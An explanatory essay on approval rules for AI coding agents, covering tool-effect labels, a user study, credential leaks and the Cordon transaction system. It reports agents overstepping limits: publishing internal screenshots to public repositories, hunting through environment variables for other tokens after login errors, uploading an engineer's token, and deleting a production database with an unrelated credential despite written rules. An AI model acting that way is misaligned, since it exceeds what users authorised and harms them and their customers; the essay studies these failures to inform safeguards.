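Here L is the eventual loss, a⁰ is the safe default and ρ is a measure of risk. If an action would exceed the agent's remaining risk budget, the system can block it, ask a person or carry out the safe default. The safe default lets the agent continue without causing an outside effect or interrupting anyone. The paper proves properties of the scheme but doesn't test it on working agents.

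Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, sort tools by what they do rather than where they act. A pure tool only computes something from its arguments, a read tool looks at data, a write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive tool makes one that nobody can undo. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it is destructive because the recipients will have read it.

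The schemes differ on three ordinary actions. Where a work doesn't discuss one of the actions, the entry follows from its scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Editing a project file | Deleting the only copy of a file | Emailing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | User's own environment | User's own environment | Affects other people |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Current user only | Current user only, irreversible | Reaches another party |
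| Zhu and colleagues | External, needs consent | External, needs consent | External, needs consent unless a built-in tool sends it |
| UT Austin | Automatic | Two people or an emergency override | Exact human approval |
| Chen | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Counts as a side effect |
| Kovalenko and Redchych | Write, no confirmation | Destructive, needs confirmation | Destructive, needs confirmation |

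The schemes largely agree about the email but disagree about the files, partly because they differ on whom an approval rule should protect. SemaClaw requires approval before the agent touches files because they belong to the user, so its rule protects the user from the agent. A rule that allows every action with "no effect beyond my machine" without approval mainly protects other people, and the user relies on backups and version control to protect their own files.

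### What people and models do with the labels

Yan also tested whether people can use such categories to set rules in advance. The 113 participants, all from the United States and outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand and passed on ten, including all seven excessive ones. The third group first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

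| Group | Participants | Excessive actions blocked | Approval prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Model passes on doubtful actions | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Participant writes rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. After adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points compared with approving everything and 14.5 points compared with the model. The second gap was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Assignment to groups was also not fully random, because Yan recruited extra people only for the third group. The original random sample had only 16 people in that group but showed similar gaps.

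Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant wanted to act. When it asked, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran under this design, participants approved 133 when asked. For private information, "never" would have blocked every excessive action and no necessary one, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read private messages.

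We can't tell from Yan's data why people approved more after writing rules, and the participants had no money or messages of their own at stake. But the result matters for any rule that lets an agent take local actions freely and requires approval for actions with outside effects, because such a rule protects other people only if the user sometimes refuses.

If users don't refuse often enough, perhaps the model could learn from the labels when to stop and ask. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small open models on simulated office tasks with labelled tools, instructing them to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. Before training, Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, completed 53% of the office tasks and made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks. Training raised its success rate to 99% and nearly eliminated the unconfirmed calls.

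The habit of asking first did not carry over well to new tools. In a simulated online shop that the model had never seen, training raised success from 74% to 83%, but unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych had kept the labels out of the tool descriptions, so the model never saw them. It had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools. They then trained a version that could see the labels, and renamed some tools so that it couldn't rely on their names. That version made 19 unconfirmed calls, an improvement that was not statistically significant.

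Larger models may use labels better, but the results still support having a program check the label before a tool call runs. The program needs no training and applies the same rule to a shop as to a calendar, provided the label is right.

### Effects that the interface does not show

MCP's hints may be too coarse even when they are right. Kovalenko and Redchych cite Trofimov and Novikov's census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that servers often supply the hints but that the hints don't describe a call's effects precisely enough. For example, a mail tool labeled open-world and not read-only might send a summary to one colleague or a customer list to a stranger.

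*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey published in November, suggests a more detailed description called an effect contract. For each of a tool's operations, the contract would list the resources the operation may access, what data it may send and to whom, and what it may change in external systems. Before letting a call run, a program could compare this list with what the user has approved.

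Zhou and Zhang illustrate the need for detail with an agent that has permission to send one summary to one person, Alice. The written policy records both limits, but the system then issues the agent a credential that simply allows it to send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would also accept a message to Bob. The limits disappeared between the policy and the credential, and no component made an error by its own rules. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition:

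α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that put it into practice, and E gives the effects that these allow. The function α translates those effects into the policy's terms, such as "send the summary to Alice". The condition holds if the policy permits every effect that the system allows. A program can check this only if the policy and the effect descriptions use a simple enough logical language, the translation misses no possible effect, and the tool cannot bypass the checks.

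Someone still has to find out what the tool does, because a call may access extra resources, forward data to another service or schedule a later action without the tool's name or arguments showing it. An effect contract that omits a possible effect gives false assurance, while one that lists effects the tool can't have will block useful work. Program analysis can reveal possible effects if the code is available. For a service that runs elsewhere, Zhou and Zhang suggest combining the developer's description with trial runs in a sandbox, records of outgoing data and checks on the results. They also suggest marking the effects that remain uncertain. They present effect contracts as a direction for research.

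A tool can also change after the user has approved it. If the issue tracker's supplier starts sending every ticket to an outside analysis company, the tool's name and arguments can stay the same. Zhou and Zhang recommend comparing a tool's code, specification and network behaviour between versions, so that someone can decide whether the old approval covers the new disclosure.

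## Local changes that later leave the machine

Even an accurate tool label describes only what a single call can do, but many outside effects take two steps. An agent saves something on the laptop, and later the agent, a colleague or another program sends it elsewhere. Saving is local, so it needs no approval under the local rule. Whoever approves the sending then has to know what the agent saved.

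### Screenshots in public repositories

On 29 September 2026 the security company Glow reported that AI coding agents had been publishing internal screenshots from their users' work. Glow's *PixelLeak* counts more than 13,000 images in over 900 public GitHub repositories. The images came from developers at more than 300 unnamed organisations, including one of the world's largest technology companies and a leading AI lab.

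Each case that Glow investigated began with a developer who wanted to show reviewers that a visual change worked. A typical case went like this:

1. The agent changed the code and saved screenshots of the page before and after on the developer's laptop.
2. It prepared a pull request in the company's private repository, which only colleagues could see.
3. It tried to add the screenshots. People can attach images to a pull request on GitHub's website, but GitHub's command-line program, which the agent was using, could add only text.
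4. The agent created a new public repository, usually under the developer's personal account, and uploaded the screenshots there.
5. It linked to the images from the private pull request, where reviewers saw them as normal.

Taking the screenshots was a local action, and the agent could have deleted them without anyone else knowing they existed. The pull request was an outside effect, but the developer had asked for it and only colleagues could read it. Uploading the screenshots to a public repository went beyond what the developer had authorized, because it let anyone see what the developer wanted to show a few reviewers.

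A gate on every action with an outside effect would have stopped the agent before the upload, so the leak is not a counterexample to the local rule. The developer might still have approved the upload. The developer wanted reviewers to see the pictures, which required some upload, and a prompt that shows a command and a file name doesn't show what is in the picture. The word "public" in the command would have been the main clue. By default, Claude Code's auto mode would treat a repository the agent had just created as external, but its classifier would also have had to estimate whether the screenshots were sensitive.

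At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent that had fixed an internal billing screen published a utility company's billing records. At a financial firm, published images showed a withdrawal screen for a named client, and two recordings showed the console that staff use to move money. The companies' security teams had little chance of noticing. In 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the part of GitHub that the company controls, and the programs that search for leaked data read only text.

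Developers at about a third of the affected organisations used gitshot, a small open-source program that puts screenshots online for reviewers. In several large organisations, the agent had found the program by itself. Gitshot's documentation warns that the repository is public, according to *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026).

At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots as a workaround in early July, and the practice became routine. Within a week, over a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a reusable file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and the skill applied to every development ticket. The agents uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, with summaries of features that were weeks or months from launch. Saving a skill is an ordinary file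 edit, so a rule based on where an action takes place would not require approval for it. But a later agent that follows the skill doesn't have to invent the workaround, and the public upload looks to it like the team's normal practice.

Glow reproduced the leak with Claude Code, running Opus 5, on a private Minesweeper project. The researchers asked the agent to change the header's colour and show the result. In its reasoning, the agent noted that GitHub fetches a pull request's images anonymously, so images stored in a private repository would appear broken. It was also trying to keep everything except one file out of the project. It decided that it had to host the images elsewhere and wrote, "so I created a new public repo". It could have asked the developer to attach them in a browser instead. The experiment makes the mechanism credible, and the leak happened without an attacker or a misread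 request. The experiment doesn't show how often agents do this, and the one-file requirement may have narrowed this agent's options.

The totals come only from Glow, which has a commercial interest in them. Heaton points out that Glow sells software for controlling agents and has not published how it found or counted the images. *The Hacker News*, a security news site, independently found about 130 public repositories created by gitshot and confirmed from the tool's code that gitshot publishes by default. These findings support part of Glow's account but not the figure of 13,000.

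GitHub had already removed the original obstacle on 1 September. Its command-line program can now attach an image directly to a pull request, except on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies host themselves. An agent that can show the images privately has no reason to make them public.

*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Glow's broad advice that security teams configure agents so that they can't work unattended. Heaton's narrower advice is that a person should approve before an agent creates a public repository, pushes to a personal account, publishes a gist (a snippet shared through GitHub), or makes a private repository public. These requirements depend on who will be able to see the result, so an agent could still push to the company's private repository without approval, even though that push also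 leaves the machine.

### Passwords in commits

The agent repairing the login page might write a database password into a settings file so that the tests can run. The edit works and affects nothing outside the laptop, and the agent commits it. If the developer deletes the line the next day, the earlier commit still contains the password, and a push uploads that commit along with the corrected one. Even if the repository is private, the company might make it public a year later, and outsiders could then read its whole history, including the password.

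GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, which are passwords, tokens and keys that let their holder act on another system. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new credentials in the 1.94 billion public GitHub commits of 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Among commits that name Claude Code as a co-author, 3.2% leaked a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

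Commits made with Claude Code leaked 31 credentials per thousand commits in August, about 2.4 times the rate for human commits, but by December the rate had fallen to 13 per thousand, the same as for human commits. GitGuardian connects the fall with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the only evidence is the timing, and better habits or tools around the model could have had the same effect. The 3.2% average for the year must also measure something slightly different from the monthly figures, because it is higher than the 3.1% of the worst month.

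Larger commits may explain part of the difference. From April, the average commit with Claude Code had about twice as many lines as one without it, which makes a credential easier to miss. By December, both commit lengths and leak rates were similar with and without Claude Code.

These figures can't show whether letting an agent commit without approval causes more leaks. GitGuardian stresses that developers still decide what to accept and push. But the data can't show how carefully they reviewed the changes, because the co-author line in a commit is the same whether the developer read every change or none.

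An agent can leak a credential by following instructions correctly. Popular setup guides often tell the user to put the key directly in an MCP configuration file, which is safe enough until someone publishes a commit containing that file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in published MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of them still worked. In January 2026, days after the personal agent OpenClaw became popular, GitGuardian detected more than 180 credentials in workspaces that OpenClaw users had made public. One of them gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation.

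A program can check for credentials when code is pushed. GitHub's Push Protection blocks many common types before they become public, and GitGuardian partly credits it for the stable number of leaks per repository. It works best on credentials whose format it already recognises, so keys from newer companies get through more easily. GitGuardian found 113,000 keys from the AI company DeepSeek in 2025. Such a check could not have recognised a customer's bill in a screenshot.

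Once a credential is public, deleting the commit doesn't retrieve the copies. The owner has to revoke the credential, which makes every copy useless, but owners often don't. Of the credentials GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026. Other leaked data, such as billing records, can't be revoked.

Private repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain a credential, which GitGuardian attributes to developers' sense that exposure there is less immediate. A developer who thinks of a commit as "only on my machine" may be less careful for the same reason.

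### Files that other programs act on

A push can cause another machine to run commands. Many teams have a build server, a shared computer that fetches new commits, builds the software and runs its tests. A file in the project lists the commands the server should run. Unless that file's path is protected, auto mode's exemption for project edits covers local changes to it. After a push, the server may run the new commands before any colleague has looked at them. It runs them with its own access, which can include the credentials for publishing the software. A developer who approves the push to share text therefore also approves running those commands on the server.

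Changes to files in a synced folder leave the machine without a push. Programs such as Dropbox watch the folder and copy each change to a server, and from there to every other computer that shares the folder. If an agent edits a file in a folder that a team shares, the team has the new version within seconds. If the agent deletes the file, it disappears for them too. Blocking the agent's network access doesn't prevent this, because the sync program makes the connection and runs outside the agent's sandbox.

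Research that Pillar Security published in July 2026 found trusted programs outside a sandbox acting on files that an agent had written inside it.

The direct reading of "local" works poorly for the synced folder. It counts the edit as local because the agent touched only the local disk, although everyone who set up the folder knows that its contents leave the machine. The user can at least check whether a folder is synced before starting the agent. A commit is harder to classify in advance, because perhaps nobody has decided yet whether to push it.

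The cases differ in when someone can last intervene before release, the moment at which a local change becomes visible outside:

| Local action | What releases it | Last chance to check |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a screenshot | An upload by the agent | Before the upload |
| Committing a password | A push, or a later decision to make the repository public | Before the push; for a private repository, outsiders still can't see it until the change |
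| Editing the build server's commands | A push, after which the server runs them | Before the push |
| Saving a file in a synced folder | The sync program, usually within seconds | Before the edit |

In the first three cases, the agent can work freely and needs approval only at the end. With the synced folder, either every edit needs approval or the agent must work somewhere the program doesn't sync.

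### Holding output until it is safe

Engineers of fault-tolerant computers, which must keep working correctly after a crash, faced a version of this problem long before AI agents. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes the standard solutions. The computers regularly save their state. After a crash, they resume from a saved state, which works as long as everything affected by the lost work can also be returned to an earlier state.

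The outside world can't go back. Suppose a bank's computer deducts €100 from an account, tells a cash machine to pay out and crashes before it has saved the deduction. When it restarts from its last saved state, the account is full again, but the customer has the money. Elnozahy and colleagues model the world as a special process that receives messages like any other but can't take part in a recovery. Before sending it anything, the system must be sure that it can recover the state from which it sent the message. Engineers call this the output commit problem. ("Commit" here means release and has nothing to do with Git.)

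The solution is to hold the message until the system has safely recorded whatever led to it. Let Dep(o) be the events that influenced an output o and that the system could not simply recompute, such as the arrival of a customer's request. Let Stable(e) mean that the record of event e would survive a crash. Then:

release(o) ⇒ Stable(e) for every e in Dep(o)

The survey compares several ways to meet this condition. With pessimistic logging, each computer records an event before the event can affect anything else. Output can then leave immediately, but ordinary work slows down. With optimistic logging, the computers keep working and save their records later in batches. Work is faster, but output must wait until the computers confirm that all the necessary records are saved. An agent's user faces a similar choice between approving each step and letting the agent work freely until something is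 about to leave the machine.

Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues applied the idea to a single computer in *Rethink the Sync* (2006). When a program saves a file, the operating system can make the program wait until the data is on the disk, which is safe but slow. It can also report success at once and write the data later, but then a power cut may destroy a file that the user believes is saved. The paper's file system lets the program continue at once but holds back any output that depends on the unsaved data, such as a "file saved" message on the screen or a message over the network, until that data is on the disk.

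They called this external synchrony, because to an observer outside the computer the system behaves as if it finished every write before the program went on. Until the results are visible outside, the system can do the work in a more convenient order. Even in demanding tests, the file system was within 7% of the speed of the fast, unsafe method, and it was up to a hundred times as fast as the ordinary safe one.

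This design draws the boundary between what the operating system can still hold back and what it can't. The screen is outside, although it is part of the laptop, because a person can't unread what it shows. Another program on the same laptop is inside, because the system can track the unsaved data into that program and hold back its output too. If a sync program read the unsaved file, for example, the system would delay its upload.

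Both methods hold output until a crash can no longer make it inconsistent with the system's records. They don't check whether anyone wants the output to leave, so they would release a password that is safely on the disk. A system for agents can hold output in the same way, but it needs a different condition for releasing it.

### Checking a whole task before release

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose such a condition in *Cordon*. Cordon is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It groups everything the agent does for one task into a transaction and holds the effects until it has checked the whole task.

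The check depends on what led to each effect. Let H be the history of the task, a sequence of events such as tool calls, results, edits and approvals. One event influences another, written eᵢ ⇝ eⱼ, if information or state from the first affects the second's content, its destination or the decision to carry it out. For an effect s, the dependencies are all the events that influenced it, directly or through any number of steps in between:

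Dep(s) = {eᵢ : eᵢ ⇝* s}

In the paper's main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads log files that happen to contain a secret key, summarises the failures, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to colleagues on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message derives from a file with a key in it. Cordon records that connection and treats the summary as derived from a secret even if the key's exact text no longer appears.

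Chen and colleagues also explain why a check on single steps can fail no matter how good the model running it is. Any check receives only part of the history. If two histories are identical in that part, but the action should go ahead in only one of them, the check will get the other wrong or block both. For example, a command to upload an image called "header" is the same whether the image shows Minesweeper or a customer's bills. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it could detect that the agent had opened the log but not that the log contained a key.

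Cordon handles a task in three phases. During preparation, it applies the agent's edits and deletions to a shadow copy of the project. The agent sees its own changes there, but the real folder stays as it was, so a sync program watching that folder would have nothing to upload. Messages and other outside effects go into an outbox and wait. During validation, Cordon examines the shadow copy, the outbox and the dependencies together. It then either applies the changes and sends the approved messages, or discards both. With "release" for the paper's "commit", the condition on a transaction T is:

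release(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

C is what the user currently wants, what the user has authorised and what the system's policy permits. E is the set of outside effects, all of which must still be waiting to take effect. W and D are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to undo. If a person has to approve something, the approval covers one object, one action and one destination, for a limited time. Cordon rolls back whole tasks, whereas two other systems, CAPER and YoloFS, can roll back single commands.

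Cordon treats local and outside effects differently after release, much as the older systems do. It can restore local files from its records, but it can't recall a message. If it crashes while sending a message, it resends it only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it records what happened for a person to resolve.

### How well Cordon worked

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks, each of which involved several tools. An agent without protection ended all 45 with a harmful effect. Simplified versions of existing defences prevented the harm in 14 tasks, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon prevented it in all 45.

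Cordon's perfect score on these tasks shows only that it enforces its own rules when it can see the relevant events. Chen and colleagues wrote the tasks by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, and the conditions that Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation. The score doesn't measure how the products in earlier sections would perform, or how Cordon would handle harms that its designers hadn't thought of.

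In one case, a helper command that looked routine added data to a file that controls remote logins. The change wasn't visible in the request, but it appeared in the shadow copy, and Cordon blocked it there. In another, a clean-up command deleted many files inside the workspace. A sandbox would allow that, as would a rule that covers only effects beyond the machine. Cordon stopped it because the number of deletions exceeded a limit.

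The cost depended on what happened to the risky actions:

| Handling of risky actions | Average time per task | Approval requests in 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.6 seconds | 0 |
| Cordon, all approved | 31.4 seconds | 45 |
| Cordon, all rejected | 23.6 seconds | 36 |
| Cordon, some of each | 31.1 seconds | 40 |

Rejection saved time because it ended risky work early. All of these tasks were designed to be risky, so the number of requests is a poor guide to how often Cordon would interrupt ordinary work. On parts of two standard tests of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. It scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one test, and 100% in both cases on the other.

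Chen and colleagues tested how easily local mistakes can be undone. They scripted five failures, let each one damage a project, undid the damage and checked whether work could resume. Cordon succeeded in all 15 trials, with a median time of about four milliseconds. Git's ordinary commands for discarding changes succeeded in none and typically left 73 differences behind, mainly because they don't remove files that Git isn't tracking. Adding a command that deletes those files raised this to 12 of 15. The other three trials failed because Git did not fully restore changed file permissions. Developers who rely on Git to reverse an agent's local changes can expect it to restore the files it tracks, but not necessarily the whole folder.

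Cordon's guarantees cover only what passes through it. If a plugin changes something in a way that Cordon can't observe, Cordon either blocks it or records that the action went beyond its control. For speed, the prototype's snapshots also leave out Git's internal folder, where commits are stored. The five kinds of risk in the test didn't include a push, which is how most of an agent's code leaves a laptop.

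### What the reviewer of a push can see

Holding all changes until release makes important ones easier to miss as the work accumulates. By Friday, a push may contain forty commits, of which one adds a password, another changes the build server's commands, and thirty-eight do what the developer expected. The developer approves them all with one decision and may never look at the two that matter. Separate prompts during the week would have shown each change individually, although the developer might have stopped reading them by the fortieth.

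The reviewers at the software vendor in Glow's report had a similar difficulty, because the screenshots they saw were the right ones and only the web address behind each picture showed that it was public. Agents there uploaded more than a thousand files to public web addresses.

*Cordon* doesn't discuss pushes, but its design partly addresses the problem. If the system has recorded where the password came from and can point to it, a person doesn't have to search forty commits for it. The system can ask about that one item, and the answer applies only to that item and its destination. The person doesn't need to review the harmless commits, and fatigue doesn't affect a program's dependency checks.

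This works only if the recorded dependencies are accurate. A language model can draw on everything it has read during a task, so nearly anything it writes after opening a file with a password could depend on that file. If Cordon recorded every such possibility, it would flag most of the agent's later work, and the user would be back to approving almost everything. If it records only the connections it can observe, such as a result passed to a command, it may miss a secret that the model rephrased from memory. The published tests don't show how often either error would occur in a long coding session.

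A delay between the local change and the push creates a further difficulty, because Cordon starts a new transaction for each task. If the agent adds a database password to a local settings file on Monday, the change may pass validation because it harms nobody there. When the developer asks for a push on Friday, Cordon has to carry over Monday's record or detect the password in the new transaction. If the developer types the push command in a separate terminal, as many do, it doesn't go through Cordon at all. A check on the receiving server, like GitHub's, would still cover that push, but it could examine only the contents of the commits.

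## Credentials stored on the machine

Approval rules usually let an agent read files freely because reading changes nothing on the disk. But a credential works for anyone who presents it, so an agent that reads a password in a settings file can immediately act on systems it couldn't access before. A password in a commit, by contrast, reaches outsiders only after somebody pushes the commit.

### What a read makes possible

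Developers keep many credentials on their laptops so that programs can log in without asking for a password each time. Some are in settings files, the saved sessions of command-line tools, or environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to programs when they start. Many are tokens, long strings of characters that stand in for a login. A service that receives a valid token carries out any request the token permits, and usually can't tell whether a person, a script or an AI agent sent it.

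Suppose the agent repairing the login page opens the project's settings file to see which database the tests use, and the file also contains the password for the live customer database. The agent has changed nothing, but it can now delete customers' accounts. By comparison, a bad edit to the login page breaks only the developer's own copy until someone pushes it.

A company can give its agent a separate account with limited rights. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, points out that such an account limits only part of what the agent can do, because keys in settings files, logs and command-line sessions let it act as someone else. Computer scientists use the term "ambient authority" for rights that a program has merely because of where it runs. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, but the argument doesn't depend on the company's data.

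Reading a file can also disclose a credential that the agent never uses. If the model runs on a company's servers, the agent sends the file's contents there, and normally sends them again with every later step. Anthropic scans file contents and command output on its servers before they enter the agent's context, but the scan is meant to detect planted instructions, not passwords. A user who accepted that the company would receive source code may not have expected to send it an employer's database password. A read can't be undone, unlike a bad edit to a file under version control. The credential's owner can only revoke it, and has to know about the read to do so.

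### Agents that went looking for credentials

One agent in Anthropic's incident log got a login error partway through a task. Without asking the user for access, it searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work. The search was entirely local apart from what went to the model. It changed no files, and the agent had not used any token it found. Anthropic nonetheless designed auto mode to block such searches because the tokens might be meant for a different task.

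Auto mode's rules forbid scanning credential stores for usable tokens but allow standard credential flows, the usual ways programs log in. The classifier can apply these rules to a shell command that lists the environment variables, but ordinary reads of project files don't go through the classifier. If the first settings file the agent opens contains a working token, the classifier can't block anything until the agent tries to use that token.

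Another agent in the log uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token from a laptop to one of Anthropic's internal computing clusters. Anthropic attributes this to an overeager model that took initiative the user hadn't intended. Because the cluster belongs to the company, a rule that treats all of the company's machines as internal would allow this destination. But anyone who could read the token on the cluster could act on GitHub as that engineer, within the token's permissions.

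In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported a similar case in *'I leaked secrets'* for the technology site TechRadar. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and the leak also included tokens for a personnel system. Listing every variable is a quick way to find one missing setting, but it also puts every password in the list into the conversation. Requesting only the missing setting would have exposed much less.

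Both searches began when the agent lacked something it needed, a working login in one case and a file in the other. A developer who gets a login error might ask a colleague for access, partly because the error can mean they aren't supposed to have it. An agent that treats the error as a bug to work around will try the next credential it finds.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the founder Jer Crane's account of what happened. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, confirmed the main technical facts in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which doesn't name the customer.

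| Step | Where it took place |
|---|---|
| The agent works on a routine task in staging, a test version of the software, and meets a credential problem | The test environment |
| It decides to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume | No action yet |
| It looks for a token and finds one for Railway in an unrelated file | **On the local machine** |
| It sends Railway a request, with the token, to delete the volume | Beyond the machine |
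| Railway deletes the volume, which holds the live database | Beyond the machine |

The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Crane believed the backups were gone too, and the company began rebuilding its bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to Railway, the request had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

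The news site ForkLog reports that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove internet domains. But the token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, and Crane said he saw no warning of this when creating it. Abdelwahab largely agrees, saying that a narrower kind of token existed but Railway hadn't made it obvious which to choose. Railway's programming interface handled the agent's request like one from any deployment script and deleted the volume at once. The same deletion through Railway's website could have been cancelled within 48 hours.

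Enforcing the local rule with an approval gate on every outside effect would have stopped the agent before it sent the request and given someone a chance to prevent the loss. It would not have stopped the agent from searching for a token. The reviewer's decision would also have been harder than the outcome suggests, because the request specified the operation, deleting a volume, but identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A developer who believed the agent was working in staging might have approved it.

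Crane had also put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, but they didn't prevent the deletion. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Live Science rightly cautions against reading this as a confession, since a model can produce a fitting apology without any insight into why it acted.

### How often agents use what they find

Four incidents show that agents do this, but not how often. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) gives some counts from a small experiment on whether written rules keep agents away from forbidden actions. Agents worked with no rules file, a 278-word rules file in the project, or a neutral file of the same length. Dhuri preregistered the hypotheses and turned off the agents' own approval prompts. Three agents each faced four kinds of temptation, with five small projects for each kind. In one kind, an expired credential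 was stored beside a token with broad rights, and the mock service the agent used had a destructive route for administrators. In most runs, a gate in front of the service blocked and logged forbidden requests.

Behind the gate, agents attempted forbidden requests in only 5 of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode running a DeepSeek model made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs with the neutral file.

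The clearest difference was in the use of a token that OpenCode found in the project. The token reached the service in all five runs without the rules file and in none of the runs with it. In one run with the file, the agent tried an administrator's token from a backup file, but the gate blocked it. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, even in ten runs, but it concerns only one agent, and no other secondary measure changed with the file. Dhuri leaves it for the next study to test.

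The gate was on in the five runs where the token got through. It blocked requests based on their route, so an agent could use a found token on any open route. A check on where a request goes can miss that the agent is using somebody else's credential.

The experiment also showed, by accident, how an agent can disclose keys just by reading them. Dhuri's test program had left keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek in every agent's environment, and in one run OpenCode listed its environment and printed all four. No agent used another company's key, but a command's output goes back to the model, so the other three companies' keys would have gone to DeepSeek.

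### Keeping credentials out of reach

The simplest remedy is to forbid the agent to read files that usually contain secrets, such as those named ".env", where many projects keep their passwords. This takes little effort and would prevent many accidental reads. But the rule covers only the places somebody thought to list, and PocketOS's token was in a file unrelated to the task. The rule also has to cover shell commands, not just the agent's reading tool, because a command can print the same file. If a sandbox enforces the rule on everything the agent starts, the project's own tests can't read the database password either, and may fail.

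A second approach keeps the token outside the sandbox altogether. Zorz (2026), in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, interviewed Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the company KloudStax, about controls on agents, including credential proxies and network limits. A credential proxy is a program that stands between the agent and a service. It typically works like this:

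1. The agent sends its request without the real token.
2. The proxy, which runs where the agent can't read its files, checks whether the request is allowed.
3. If it is, the proxy adds the token and forwards the request.
4. The service's answer goes back to the agent.

The agent can't print, commit or upload a token it never receives, and the company that runs the model doesn't receive it either. Withholding the token would have prevented the upload to Anthropic's cluster, if the agent couldn't reach another copy.

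The agent can still use the token's rights through the proxy. If PocketOS had put its account-wide token behind a proxy that approved all requests to Railway, the agent could have deleted the database without seeing the token. (A program tricked into using its own rights for someone else is called a confused deputy.) Railway's interface accepts deletions and harmless queries at the same address, so the proxy would need rules for telling them apart by their contents. Somebody has to write such rules for every service the agent uses.

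The third remedy is to limit the damage a token can do. According to Abdelwahab, a Railway token can cover a whole account, a single workspace, or a single project, and the user can narrow a project token to one environment. A token for staging alone could not have deleted a production volume. But PocketOS made its token to manage domains, perhaps including those of the live product. The three types limit where the holder can act, but Abdelwahab mentions no way to limit which operations the holder can perform, so even a token for one project might have let the agent delete that project's database. Railway offers finer permissions through a separate login system for outside applications.

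Short lifetimes also help, because a token that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it in an old file a month later. But the token is no safer during that hour, and a program that renews it needs a longer-lasting credential, which must also be stored somewhere. Railway's newer connection for agents has the user log in through a browser, choose which projects the agent may reach and issue short-lived tokens that aren't saved on disk. It also gives the agent a fixed set of tools. This rules out operations outside the set, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. Abdelwahab concludes from the fixed set that an agent can't "go rogue", which is too strong.

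Railway also now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, as it already did on its website, so the owner can reverse a deletion that a broad token made possible. This does nothing about a stolen or copied token, and it protects data only on services that offer such a delay.

### Credentials that the task needs

An agent may need a credential for many ordinary tasks, such as pushing to the company's repository, installing a private package or running tests against a database. If every read of a credential required approval, the user would get many requests, most of them harmless, which is the problem the local rule was meant to solve. In Yan's experiment, most participants who had chosen "ask" for private information then let the assistant read private messages.

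More attentive users would not fully solve this, because a prompt can't show them everything a credential permits. Crane's company had created the Railway token itself, but Crane didn't know it could delete a volume. An approval prompt for reading the file that contained the token would have revealed even less, since the file had nothing to do with databases.

If a user approves a command permanently, the agent prompts them less often, but the record of that approval can contain credentials. Claude Code saves these commands in a file, including any password or key typed into them, so a user can store a credential there without meaning to. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials saved this way in 1,994 public GitHub repositories.

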